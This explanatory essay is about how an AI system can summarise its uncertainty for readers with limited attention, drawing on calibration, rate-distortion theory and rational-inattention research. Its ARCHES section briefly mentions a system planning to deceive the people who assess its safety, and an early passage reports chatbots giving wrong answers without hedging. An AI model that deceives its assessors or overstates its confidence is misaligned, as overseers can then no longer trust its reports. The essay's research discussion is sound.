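# How much of its uncertainty an AI should convey given limited human attention

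## What an AI has to leave out when it reports to a person

Many AI systems work with probabilities. A program that reads medical records can assign a probability to each possible diagnosis. A language model that is asked the same question a hundred times may give one answer seventy times and other answers the remaining thirty. The probabilities a system assigns to the possible answers make up its belief distribution. ("Belief" is shorthand here and implies nothing about what goes on inside the machine.) Users rarely see the whole distribution. They see a summary, such as a number, a phrase, a list, a paragraph or a warning, or they see nothing at all. Nearly every summary leaves something out, and the practical problem is to work out what the reader can do without.

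### One belief distribution, six reports

Take a patient with a fever and shortness of breath. An AI system has processed the chart and gives pneumonia 75%, heart failure 15%, and a blood clot in the lung 10%. The numbers are only for illustration. The doctor could get any of these:

| Form | What the doctor reads | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer | "Pneumonia." | Every probability and both alternatives |
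| Answer with a percentage | "Pneumonia, 75%." | How the other 25% divides |
| Hedged phrase | "Probably pneumonia." | The numbers and both alternatives |
| List | "Pneumonia, heart failure or a clot." | How likely each one is |
| Paragraph | All three, with numbers and the evidence for each | Little, if the doctor reads to the end |
| Request for review | "Please check this patient." | The diagnoses themselves |

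When an AI reports only its top diagnosis, the reader can't tell whether it gave pneumonia a 75% or a 99% probability. Chatbots have often answered this way, without conveying their uncertainty. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review asked several of them to identify news articles from snippets. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time and hedged in only 7.5% of its responses (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, 2025).

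A percentage solves part of this problem, but perhaps not the part the doctor cares about most. The remaining 25% could be nearly all heart failure or nearly all clot, and a clot can kill within hours.

Readers have to turn a hedged phrase back into a number, and they differ widely in the number they choose. According to research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Even people who approve the same phrase can disagree about what it means. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes a 1951 American intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Sherman Kent asked the colleagues who had approved that wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ran from 1:4 to 4:1, or from 20% to 80%. Numbers can also mislead, though less severely. People hear 50% as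 approximate and 52% as exact, so an AI that reports 73.6% can suggest more precision than it has.

Lists can also fail in a less obvious way, by meeting their accuracy target while omitting a possible diagnosis. A prediction set is a list that contains the right answer with a stated frequency, such as 90%. The probabilities of pneumonia and heart failure already add up to 90%, so the shortest list that meets the target leaves off the clot.

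When an AI asks a person to review something, the person can see that it is concerned but can't easily tell how much of the concern comes from the probability of trouble and how much from the stakes. Something similar happened among humans in October 2005, when a survey asked for the chance that the H5N1 bird flu virus would start to spread efficiently between people within three years. Most public health experts said about 10%, while technology experts gave higher numbers. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the likeliest explanation is that the technology experts had seen how worried the health experts were and assumed the probability was high. But the health experts had good reason to worry even at 10%, because they expected the disease to kill 15% of those who caught it.

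A system could also decline to answer whenever it is unsure, but it would then withhold many correct answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong and separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as the average method in the literature. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With the best separation they found in published results, it would still lose about 28%.

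### Calibration and faithfulness

A report of "75%" can be right in two separate ways. One is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 75% of all the cases given 75% should turn out that way. Weather forecasters do well on this, since it rains about 70% of the time when they give a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of a whole set of reports, so a single forecast can't pass or fail the test unless it says 0% or 100%. A model can also be calibrated without being useful. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but the user learns nothing about which answers to doubt.

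Faithfulness compares the summary with the belief distribution and leaves the world out of it. A faithful summary matches what the system believes, true or not. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, score it as

F = 1 − |D − C|,

where D is how decisive the wording sounds and C is the system's internal confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Wording that sounds 0.9 certain on top of an internal confidence of 0.6 scores 0.7.

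Suppose a system gives each of a hundred patients a 90% chance of having pneumonia, reports "90%" every time, and sixty of them have it. Every report is faithful to the system's belief, but the calibration is off by 30 points. Better wording wouldn't have helped, because the beliefs were wrong. Yona and colleagues call errors that a model makes with real confidence "honest mistakes", and they think only more knowledge can remove them. Reports can also be well calibrated but unfaithful. A system might give half its patients a 95% chance and the other half 55%, be right at those rates, and report "75%" for everyone. Each report would then be 20 points away from the system's own estimate.

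Checking faithfulness requires estimating C, since language models have no direct readout of it. Gani and colleagues estimated it from the model's internal states, from the probabilities it gave to each next word or word fragment, and from how consistently it repeated a reasoning step when they sampled that step again. For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on a set of very hard expert questions, the three estimates averaged 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70, respectively. The confidence expressed in its wording averaged about 0.55, so the wording understated the model's confidence by a lot or hardly at all, depending on the estimator. The model answered 11% of the questions correctly, but these scores concern steps of reasoning and needn't match the accuracy of final answers. Any statement about how faithful a model is should therefore specify the method used to estimate C.

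### What a number is worth to a decision

A report can be calibrated and faithful but still useless to the doctor. The value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve if the person deciding sees the information first.

Say the doctor can either scan for the clot or skip the scan. A scan always finds the clot, but it carries a loss of 5 points, counting money, radiation and delay. A missed clot is a loss of 100. If the probability of a clot is p, skipping loses 100p points on average, so she should scan whenever p is above 5%. At 10%, skipping would lose 10 points on average, so she scans.

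Suppose instead that she reads only "Pneumonia." She knows from experience that half the patients with this message have a 10% chance of a clot and half have a 2% chance, for an average of 6%. She would lose an average of 6 points per patient by skipping the scan and 5 by scanning, so she scans everybody. If she could see the probability, she would scan the 10% patients, losing 5 points each, and skip the 2% patients, losing an average of 2 points each, for an overall average of 3.5. The value of the information is therefore 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 points per patient. This is also the regret of the bare answer, which is how much worse her decisions are, on average, than those she would make with the full belief distribution.

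If the two groups' probabilities had been 10% and 30%, reporting the probability would not have helped with this decision, because she would scan either way. In the original example, a flag showing whether the probability of a clot is above 5% recovers all 1.5 points, so she doesn't need the exact probability. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy summaries, generalises this kind of saving.

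The flag works only for a doctor whose costs match those used to set it. At a clinic where a scan means a long ambulance ride and costs 15, the doctor should skip the scan when the probability is 10%, so a flag set at 5% would mislead her. A system that serves both places does better to report the probability itself. Proper scoring rules, which are formulas that give an honest forecast the best expected score, reward this kind of report.

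### How much a person can take in

A person reading an AI's report has an attention budget, a limit on how much they can read or how many cases they can review with care. Without that limit, a full paragraph would usually be better than a shorter report.

The best estimate of reading speed comes from Brysbaert's 2019 review, *How many words do we read per minute?*, which pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, and most read between 175 and 300. Brysbaert found no evidence of a faster way of reading, other than scanning a page for particular words. A 120-word paragraph about the patient would therefore take about 30 seconds to read.

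Whether half a minute is a lot depends on the job. In *Enhanced pneumothorax visualization in ICU patients using portable chest radiography*, a study of how well people spot collapsed lungs, five readers averaged between 51 and 89 seconds on their first look at an X-ray. The paragraph would lengthen that by between a third and more than a half. In the first experiment of *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022), hospital residents working through written cases with no time limit took nearly six minutes per case, so an extra half minute might be tolerable.

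Interruptions also break up the time people have. Emergency doctors face 9.7 interruptions an hour, about one every six minutes, and primary care doctors face 3.9. *Workflow interruption and nurses’ mental workload in electronic health record tasks* reported 14 for nurses working in electronic records. The evidence so far is stronger that interruptions slow people down than that they reduce accuracy. In three experiments with 150 residents in all, Alajaji and colleagues found no loss of diagnostic accuracy, though they had expected one. The interrupted doctors were slower in every experiment, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. The samples were small, so the experiments could have missed a modest effect on accuracy. The review *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* similarly linked interruptions to heavier mental load and delays across studies,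 but to more errors in just one.

Alert fatigue seems to depend on how many messages arrive together. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a computer reminder for each additional reminder per visit, while the number of patients they saw made no difference.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, that throughput is the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second. The paper takes tasks with clear right answers and calculates how many possibilities a person selects among in a given time.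 For example, an advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's throughput is about 10 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister warn that many of the estimates could be off by a factor of two. Their table puts reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, well above their overall estimate. Brysbaert's slower reading rate, at five characters a word and one bit a character, gives about 20. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the count leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk, though he accepted the argument for conscious tasks.

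Neither figure measures attention directly. The words-per-minute figure is for people reading ordinary prose, without checking it against a chart or making a decision afterwards. The throughput figure comes largely from practised people doing tasks they already understand. There are 231 ways to divide 100% among three diagnoses when each is rounded to the nearest 5 points, which is just under 8 bits. At 10 bits per second, the doctor would absorb the whole belief distribution in less than a second and wouldn't need a summary, which is absurd. Neither figure includes the slow part, which is working out what a 10% chance of a clot means for this patient.

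### Where the question comes from

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) contains an early statement of the problem in AI safety. It surveys 29 research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. One is "calibrated confidence reports", in which roughly 90% of the statements that a system assigns a probability of 89% to 91% should turn out to be true.

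Critch and Krueger argued that before anyone deploys a powerful AI system, there should be a well-calibrated prediction that it is aligned with human interests, or at least that humans could still stop it. They also listed more routine uses for calibration. Low confidence could trigger extra human oversight, and a system that can identify its own uncertainty can make better use of limited human feedback. For that last use, the system only has to choose what to ask people about better than random selection would. They warned that calibrated safety reports may be hardest to get from a system capable of planning to deceive the people who assess it.

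Their proposal is mainly about getting the number right. Someone with only a minute to spare still has to read it, which raises three more questions. Should a given decision use the distance from the belief distribution, the calibration error or the regret as its measure of loss? When is a long faithful summary better than a short one, if the reader may stop halfway? And when there are more cases than anyone can review carefully, which should an oversight tool show its reviewers?

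## One known decision and the fewest bits it needs

The doctor deciding on a scan had only two options, so a flag was enough. Other decisions have hundreds of options, and sometimes even the shortest adequate message is too long to read. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s and 1950s, gives the exact trade-off between how much information a message carries and how much the reader loses because of what it leaves out. The version below assumes that the sender knows the reader's options and losses. That assumption fails when a forecast has many readers with different stakes.

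### The command post and the outpost

*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) illustrates the theory with a military command center that waits to hear from an outpost before issuing orders. The outpost has weather sensor readouts and full transcripts of intercepted enemy messages. If it sent everything, the command center could write orders for individual soldiers. How much worse do the orders get if the outpost sends less?

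The number of bits the outpost needs to send depends partly on how predictable its observations are, since the command center gains nothing from hearing what it already expected. It also depends on how much the right order varies with the details. If the command center would order a retreat in any weather, the outpost can leave out the weather. An AI system reporting to a person is like the outpost, and the person is like the command center.

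Let x be the situation, meaning everything the outpost knows, and let a be the order. The loss ℓ(a, x) is the reward of the best possible order in situation x minus the reward of order a, and its average is the regret. If we use regret as the distortion, leaving a fact out of the summary adds no distortion when that fact wouldn't have changed the decision.

The rate is the mutual information between situation and order, which measures how closely the order depends on the situation:

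I(X; A) = Σ p(x) p(a|x) log₂ [p(a|x) / p(a)],

where the sum runs over all situations and orders. Here p(a|x) is the probability of giving order a in situation x, and p(a) is how often the command center gives that order overall. If it gives the same order every day, the two are equal and the rate is zero. If it has four orders that it uses equally often, and the situation always settles which one, the rate is 2 bits.

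The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest rate that keeps the average loss at or below D:

R(D) = min I(X; A), subject to E[ℓ(A, X)] ≤ D.

The minimum is over every rule for turning situations into orders, including randomized ones. As Russo and Van Roy point out, R(D) never exceeds the entropy of the best order, which is the average number of bits needed to identify it. The length of the transcripts doesn't matter. In the pneumonia example, reporting all three probabilities to the nearest 5 points took almost 8 bits, while the choice between scanning and skipping never needs more than 1.

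### The price of a yes-or-no answer

The simplest case has two equally likely situations, two actions, and a loss of 1 for each wrong action. D is then just the error rate, and for error rates up to 50%

R(D) = 1 − H(D), with H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂ (1 − D).

The reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the right answer. After she acts on the message, the only remaining uncertainty is whether her action was wrong, which is at most H(D) bits at an error rate of D. The message must therefore have supplied at least 1 − H(D) bits.

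| Error rate | Bits per decision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.92 |
| 0% | 1 |

Preventing each additional error takes more bits as accuracy improves. Cutting the error rate from 50% to 25% takes 0.19 bits per decision and prevents 25 errors per hundred decisions. Cutting it from 1% to zero takes 0.08 bits per decision and prevents one error per hundred, which is more than ten times as many bits per error prevented.

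A fraction of a bit only makes sense as an average over many decisions. Suppose the sender has a hundred yes-or-no answers and can tolerate ten errors. The obvious method is to send 80 of the answers and let the reader guess the other 20, getting about half of those wrong. This takes 80 bits, while the formula gives a minimum of 53. The sender can approach that minimum by encoding a long batch of answers together and spreading the errors over all of them.

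### Finding the best rule

In bigger problems there is no neat formula for R(D), but the best rule always has the same form. Put a weight β on the loss and look for the rule that minimises

I(X; A) + β E[ℓ(A, X)].

Increasing β puts more weight on good decisions relative to short messages, so varying β over its full range traces out the whole curve.

Let q(a) be the overall frequency of each action, and hold it fixed for now. In each situation x, the task is to choose the probabilities p(a|x) that minimise

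Σ p(a|x) [ln (p(a|x) / q(a)) + β ℓ(a, x)],

with the sum over actions. (Natural logarithms make the algebra cleaner.) Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to 1, forces the bracket to take the same value for every action. Solving for p(a|x) gives

p(a|x) = q(a) e^(−β ℓ(a, x)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. In words, an action's probability is proportional to its overall frequency times exp(−β × loss). When β is zero the situation drops out and the reader acts from habit. As β grows, the best action takes over.

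The rule depends on the overall frequencies of the actions, and those frequencies depend on the rule. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, from 1972, handles this by alternating between two steps, which Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) describe in *Deciding What to Learn*. It computes the overall frequency of each action under the current rule, then uses those frequencies to update the rule. Their learning agent penalises squared regret, but the steps are the same for plain regret. Neither step can make the total worse. Kamatsuka, Yoshida and colleagues (2022), in *An Algorithm for Computing the Stratonovich's Value of Information*, show that the alternation converges to the best possible value because the quantity it minimises is convex (bowl-shaped).

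The doctor's problem can be solved by hand. As before, half her patients have a 10% chance of a clot and half have a 2% chance, so wrongly skipping a scan has a regret of 5 points and wrongly ordering one has a regret of 3. We set β = ln 2, so that each point of regret halves an action's weight, and start by assuming she scans half the time.

For a 10% patient, scanning has weight 1/2 and skipping has weight 1/2 × 1/32, so the rule scans 97.0% of these patients. For a 2% patient, scanning has weight 1/2 × 1/8 and skipping has weight 1/2, so the rule scans 11.1% of them. This raises the overall scanning frequency from 50% to 54.0%. Repeating the steps gives 55.1%, then 55.4%, and the frequency settles at 55.5%. By then the rule scans 97.6% of the 10% patients and 13.5% of the 2% patients. It makes far more unnecessary scans than wrong skips because a wrong skip loses more points. Its rate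 is 0.62 bits and its regret is 0.26 points per patient.

### What a limited message is worth

In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Ruslan Stratonovich studied the same trade-off by fixing the amount of information and asking how much it could improve a decision. Kamatsuka and colleagues write his value of information as the expected loss with no message minus the smallest expected loss achievable with R bits. This value, plotted against R, is the rate-distortion curve with the axes swapped and the loss turned into a gain.

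The flag takes one bit and removes all 1.5 points of the doctor's regret. The 0.62-bit rule removes 1.24 points, or 82% of the total. Removing the other 18% takes another 0.38 bits.

Stratonovich considered more than one way to limit information, and for a human reader the choice makes a real difference. Belavkin (2014), in *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*, sets out his three versions:

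- Shannon's version limits the mutual information between situation and action.
- Boltzmann's version requires the situation to fix the message and limits the message's entropy, so rare messages add little.
- Hartley's version limits the number of different messages the sender can choose from, however often each one comes up.

An alarm that goes off for one patient in a hundred has two states, on and off, so it uses 1 bit by Hartley's count. Its entropy is 0.08 bits, because it is nearly always off. If it also missed some cases at random, the mutual information would be lower still. A limit of a given size is therefore loosest in Shannon's version and tightest in Hartley's, and the best achievable value falls from Shannon's version to Hartley's. Stratonovich also proved that the three versions agree asymptotically, which in practice means over long runs of decisions that the sender encodes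 together.

One doctor reading about one patient is far from that limit, and Hartley's count fits her case best. Cutting the rate from 1 bit to 0.62 saves her no reading, because she still reads either "scan" or "skip", and now the word is sometimes wrong. Her regret is 1.5 with one possible message and zero with two, and there is no option in between. She can't use the savings from batching either. A code that packs a hundred answers into 53 bits has about nine quadrillion possible messages, so she would need a computer to turn hers back into a hundred decisions, and the computer could just show her the hundred answers directly.

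Entropy becomes a better measure of reading time when the same person reads many reports in a shift and the common message can be very short. If the AI shows nothing for 99 patients and a paragraph for the hundredth, the average reading time depends mostly on how often paragraphs appear, and adding a second kind of paragraph hardly changes it. But entropy measures the average length of messages in an ideal code, so a familiar word and an obscure abbreviation count the same if they appear equally often.

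Mutual information is still useful for describing how much the reader takes in. A perfect flag on the screen supplies 1 bit, but a doctor who glances at it between interruptions may take in less.

### Charging the reader for each bit

Economists have built a theory of such readers, called rational inattention. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel with a finite capacity in Shannon's sense. Many later models replace the fixed capacity with a price. The reader decides what to pay attention to, and how closely, so as to maximise

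expected payoff − κ × I(X; A),

where κ is the mental cost of a unit of information. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, show that such a person chooses at random in a specific pattern, a generalised version of the multinomial logit, a formula that economists already used to predict choices among products or routes. The pattern depends on the payoffs and on what the person believed beforehand. It is the rule derived above, with β equal to 1/κ. So the same equation describes a sender who economises on the message and a reader who economises on reading it.

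In the doctor's example, β = ln 2 means that she loses exactly 1 point for each bit she takes in. Suppose the AI shows her a perfect flag for each patient. She would lose 1 point per patient by reading every flag carefully, and 1.5 by ignoring the flags and scanning everyone. Her best option is to skim, which means taking in 0.62 bits per patient and losing 0.26 points to mistakes, for a total loss of about 0.89 points. Her mistakes here come from skimming the flags, which are already perfectly accurate.

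If reading the flag takes effort worth more than about 5.3 points per bit, she should stop looking at it altogether. The whole flag is worth only 1.5 points, but the threshold is this high because the first small amount of attention, enough to catch the most obvious cases for skipping, is worth much more per bit than the rest. With a reader like this, a sender can sometimes get better decisions by withholding detail, as the case of the loan officers illustrates.

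*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) simulates a decision-maker choosing among three uncertain options under an increasing penalty for using information. When the penalty was low, the decision-maker chose each option about as often as its beliefs made that option the best. At moderate penalties it dropped the worst option, then the middle one, leaving only the option that was best on average. At very high penalties it chose at random. Random choice can't be the true optimum there, since always choosing the option that is best on average also uses no information and earns a higher average reward. The result probably comes from running the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm for a limited number of rounds from a uniform starting point. Someone with no attention to spare should fall back on a good default, as the doctor does when she scans everybody.

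### Do bits measure mental effort?

All of this would be more useful if processing a bit took a stable amount of mental effort. The best support for that comes from *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* (Liu, Gershman and Bari, 2025), which analysed data from 97, 99, 153 and 119 people in four experiments. Participants saw a picture and pressed a key, and each picture had one key that gave the highest reward. The mutual information between picture and key is high for someone who presses the right key for every picture and low for someone who presses a favourite key most of the time.

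The first experiment varied the pause between trials from zero to two seconds. Careful choices take longer, and when there is no pause, that extra time could have gone to more trials. A person trying to earn the most per minute should therefore use fewer bits when the pauses are short, and participants did. They used more bits when they had more pictures to tell apart (up to six in the second experiment and seven in the third) and when the larger reward in the fourth experiment was 2.5 cents instead of 0.025 cents.

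In all four experiments, people earned close to the maximum possible for the number of bits they used. But they consistently used fewer bits than would have earned them the most, even after accounting for time. Liu and colleagues took the gap as a sign that using bits takes mental effort. They compared models in which bits take no effort, each bit takes the same effort, or total effort grows quadratically, so that each additional bit takes more effort than the one before. The quadratic model predicted behaviour best every time.

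That last finding warrants caution. Liu and colleagues registered their behavioural predictions in advance, but they chose the cost models after seeing the data. In the low-reward half of the fourth experiment, where less than a cent was at stake in total, the theory implied that people should make no effort. They did make an effort, so the researchers had to assume that being right felt worth 75% of the high reward. The tasks also tested memory for which key went with which picture, whereas a doctor reading a sentence about a clot has less to memorise and more to interpret.

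The strongest evidence against the assumption that each bit takes the same effort comes from Dean and Neligh's *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2018). They showed students 100 red and blue balls on a screen and paid them for choosing correctly based on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone could get every answer right by counting, but very few did.

One experiment, with 28 people, tested whether attention responds to incentives. Participants chose between a safe option and a slightly risky one, and in some rounds they also had a third option whose payoff depended heavily on the state of the balls. The third option gave people a reason to look more closely, so they more often noticed when the slightly risky option was the best choice. In that state of the balls, they picked it 55.6% of the time, up from 28.3% without the third option. Theories with fixed attention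 can't explain this increase, because in them adding an option never makes an existing one more popular. So people adjust how closely they look, as rational inattention requires.

People adjusted their accuracy to the reward much less than they would if each bit of information took the same effort. In the second experiment, 52 people had to judge whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. A correct answer earned a chance of winning $40, which ranged from 5% to 95%. Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. If each bit took the same effort, the logarithm of the odds of being right should grow in proportion to the reward. Accuracy of 67% means odds of about 2 to 1, so multiplying the reward by 19 should have raised the odds to 2 to the power of 19, or roughly half a million to one, but they rose only to 3 to 1.

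Part of that gap could come from averaging over people who differ greatly in how much effort attention takes them. Some barely looked at the screen for any reward, while others were nearly always right. Dean and Neligh therefore also compared each person's accuracy across reward levels. In 66 of 221 such comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than it would if every bit took the same effort, and in 8 it rose faster. The rest were statistically compatible with that assumption. Sims's fixed-capacity model fits no better, since it implies that accuracy shouldn't rise with the reward at all.

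Another experiment, with 23 people, exposed a deeper problem with the Shannon model, which assumes that every bit takes the same effort. Participants judged whether more than 50 balls were red, for the same $10 whatever the exact number. Mutual information takes no account of how similar two situations look, so the model predicts as many mistakes with 60 red balls as with 51, however much effort each bit takes. In fact, errors clustered around 50, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further away. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, call the property that failed here "Invariance under Compression" and identify it as the key axiom of the Shannon model.

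This second failure may do less damage to reports of probabilities than it did in the laboratory. A doctor whose threshold is 5% will easily mix up 4.9% and 5.1%, but the mistake loses her only 0.1 points because her two options are almost equally good near the threshold. In the ball task, a mistake right next to the threshold could mean getting nothing instead of the full $10. In problems like the doctor's, the situations that are hardest to tell apart are often those where confusing them matters least, but this isn't true of two drug names that look alike and have opposite effects.

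The models that fitted Dean and Neligh's data best made similar situations harder to distinguish and replaced the constant cost per bit with a more flexible one. That agrees with the quadratic cost in Liu and colleagues' experiments, since a rising cost per bit also makes people respond sluggishly to higher rewards. However, Dewan and Neligh (2019), in *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, found that most people did better as rewards rose but got mixed evidence on whether information costs are convex, as they would have to be if the cost per bit keeps rising. Someone designing reports can reasonably use bits to predict the direction of an effect, such as higher stakes drawing more attention or finer distinctions requiring more of it, but shouldn't apply a cost per bit measured on one task to another.

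### When the reader passes the message on

So far each message has led to only one decision. In practice, a doctor may copy the AI's summary into the chart, where the next doctor takes it as a starting point. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025) studied this kind of chain in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* to learn whether small differences in communication could explain why human knowledge accumulates over generations when that of other species doesn't.

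Their simulated learners estimate the probabilities of three outcomes, which are really 70%, 20% and 10%. Each learner makes one observation, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and passes its belief distribution to the next learner through a channel with a limited rate. The next learner starts from the belief it receives. The researchers used the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to find the best channel at each rate, measuring distortion by the distance between the belief sent and the belief received.

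After 20 generations, chains that passed 2 or 3 bits per generation had less accurate beliefs than chains that passed none. Accuracy began to improve at around 5 bits and then rose so steeply that a fraction of a bit could determine whether a chain kept learning or stalled. Chains needed more than 6 or 7 bits to beat a lone learner who started from scratch with one observation. Capacity beyond about 9 bits made almost no difference.

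A little information can be worse than none for the learners in the chain because they can't ignore the message, as a decision-maker ordinarily could, even though R(D) never rises as the allowed loss increases. Even at zero bits, the channel delivers a fixed belief, centred on equal chances for all three outcomes and held as firmly as if someone had seen each outcome three times. A learner's single real observation can't outweigh those nine imaginary ones. The damage comes from taking a vague message at face value, and a reader who knew how much the channel had garbled the original could discount it accordingly.

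The choice of distortion measure also matters. The channel preserves beliefs as well as it can on average across all those a learner might hold, and at middling rates some beliefs almost never get through intact. If one of these is a necessary step towards the truth, the chain stalls there. A channel built for a single known decision could use its few bits for the distinctions that matter to that decision, but it would work badly for any other.

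Prystawski and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to chains of this kind in general. Suppose the truth is one of N equally likely possibilities. The probability that the chain ends up with the wrong one is at least

1 − (B + 1) / log₂ N,

where B is the smaller of two totals: the bits that the learners pass to one another, and the bits about the truth in their first beliefs and all their observations. With 1,024 possibilities and B equal to 4, the chain fails at least half the time. Better communication helps only up to the point where the evidence itself runs out.

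The exact thresholds depend on the task, but the general pattern held when the researchers varied the distortion measure and other settings. A bigger limitation is that the study used no human participants, only simulated learners that reason perfectly from whatever information they receive and always trust it. Letting the learners choose successful predecessors to learn from made up for some of the lost bits, and Prystawski and colleagues expect that real organisms would rely on their own experience wherever communication is too poor to help.

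## One forecast for readers with different stakes

A weather service publishes one chance of rain for farmers, roofers and people wondering about an umbrella, and it can't ask each of them how much a wrong forecast would harm them. An AI system that estimates the chance of a fault in a software update is in the same position if several customers read the estimate. Applying rate-distortion theory requires a distortion measure, which specifies how bad each error is. The sender has to choose one without knowing the readers' losses, and every choice favours some readers over others.

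### What one reader gains

Let p be the probability that an update contains a fault, and suppose every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Shipping a faulty update causes a loss of 1, and holding back any update, faulty or not, causes a loss of t. The average loss from shipping is therefore p, so a reader should ship when p is below t and hold the update back when p is above t. Readers differ only in their threshold t, which might be 0.01 for a bank and 0.9 for a hobbyist.

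Take a reader with t = 0.2. With no information she faces an average fault probability of 0.5, so she holds every update and loses 0.20. If she knows p, she ships the fifth of updates with p below 0.2, which have a fault 10% of the time, and holds the rest. Her average loss is then

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.18.

The whole forecast is worth 0.02 to her. One bit indicating whether p exceeds 0.2 is worth the same, because it leads her to the same actions. But one bit indicating whether p exceeds 0.5 is worth nothing to her, because even the updates with p below 0.5 have an average fault probability of 0.25. That is above her threshold, so she holds every update and still loses 0.20.

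A reader with t = 0.5 would rank the two flags the other way round. The flag at 50% gives her 0.125, the most the forecast can be worth to her, while the flag at 20% gives her 0.08.

### Reporting in bands

A sender who doesn't know a reader's threshold t could divide the range from 0 to 1 into k equal bands and report which one contains the probability p. The reader can make the wrong decision only if that band contains t, because all the probabilities in any other band are on the same side of her threshold. When the band does contain t, she acts on its average, which is its midpoint.

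Suppose t is in the lower half of its band. The midpoint is above t, so she holds every update in the band. That is a mistake for those with p between the band's lower edge, a, and t. Each such update loses her t − p more than it should, so her regret is

∫ (t − p) dp, from a to t, = (t − a)²/2.

The upper half is symmetric. Regret is greatest when the threshold is at the midpoint, 1/(2k) from either edge, where it equals 1/(8k²). If thresholds are spread evenly, the distance to the nearest edge is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1/(2k), and the average regret is 1/(24k²).

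| Bands | Bits | Worst regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1250 | 0.0417 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0313 | 0.0104 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0078 | 0.0026 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |

Each additional bit divides both columns by four. With ten bands, which amount to reporting in tenths, no reader's regret exceeds 1/800 of the loss from a shipped fault. More bands don't help every reader, though. The reader with t = 0.2 has no regret with five bands, because one of the edges falls on her threshold, but she has a regret of 0.00125 with eight.

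These losses are absolute, and even a small one can be the forecast's entire value to a reader whose t is very low or very high. For a bank with t = 0.01, the full forecast is worth only 0.00005 per update, and ten bands are worth nothing, because the lowest band averages 5% and the bank holds every update. If a shipped fault costs the bank ten million dollars, 0.00005 is $500 per update.

### Who is behind squared error and log loss

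If the sender reports the midpoint of each band as its forecast, the mean squared error is 1/(12k²), exactly twice the average regret. The same relationship holds without bands. Suppose the true probability is p and the sender reports q. Only readers with thresholds between p and q act wrongly, and each loses |t − p|. Averaging over evenly spread thresholds gives

∫ |t − p| dt, between p and q, = (p − q)²/2.

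So a sender who minimises squared error is minimising the average regret of a crowd whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Other scoring rules correspond to other mixes of readers. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out Schervish's 1989 proof that any sufficiently regular proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted total of the losses at every threshold. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a fault as 1 and no fault as 0, and it gives every threshold the same weight, 2. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability of the actual outcome. Its weight at threshold t is 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1.

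The extra log loss from reporting q when the truth is p is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and integrating |t − p|/(t(1 − t)) between p and q gives the same expression. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, describe log loss as regret spread evenly over the log-odds of the threshold. On that scale, readers with thresholds between 1% and 10% count for as much as all those between 50% and 92%. Under squared error they count for less than a quarter as much.

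If one forecaster reports 45% when the truth is 50%, and another reports 1% when the truth is 6%, squared error rates the two errors equally bad. Log loss rates the second nearly 12 times as bad, because that error misleads readers with thresholds between 1% and 6%, for whom a fault is many times worse than a delay. A sender who cares about log loss should also use narrower bands near 0% and 100%. With many bands, the best width at probability p is proportional to the cube root of p(1 − p), so a band near 1% should be about a third as wide as one near 50%.

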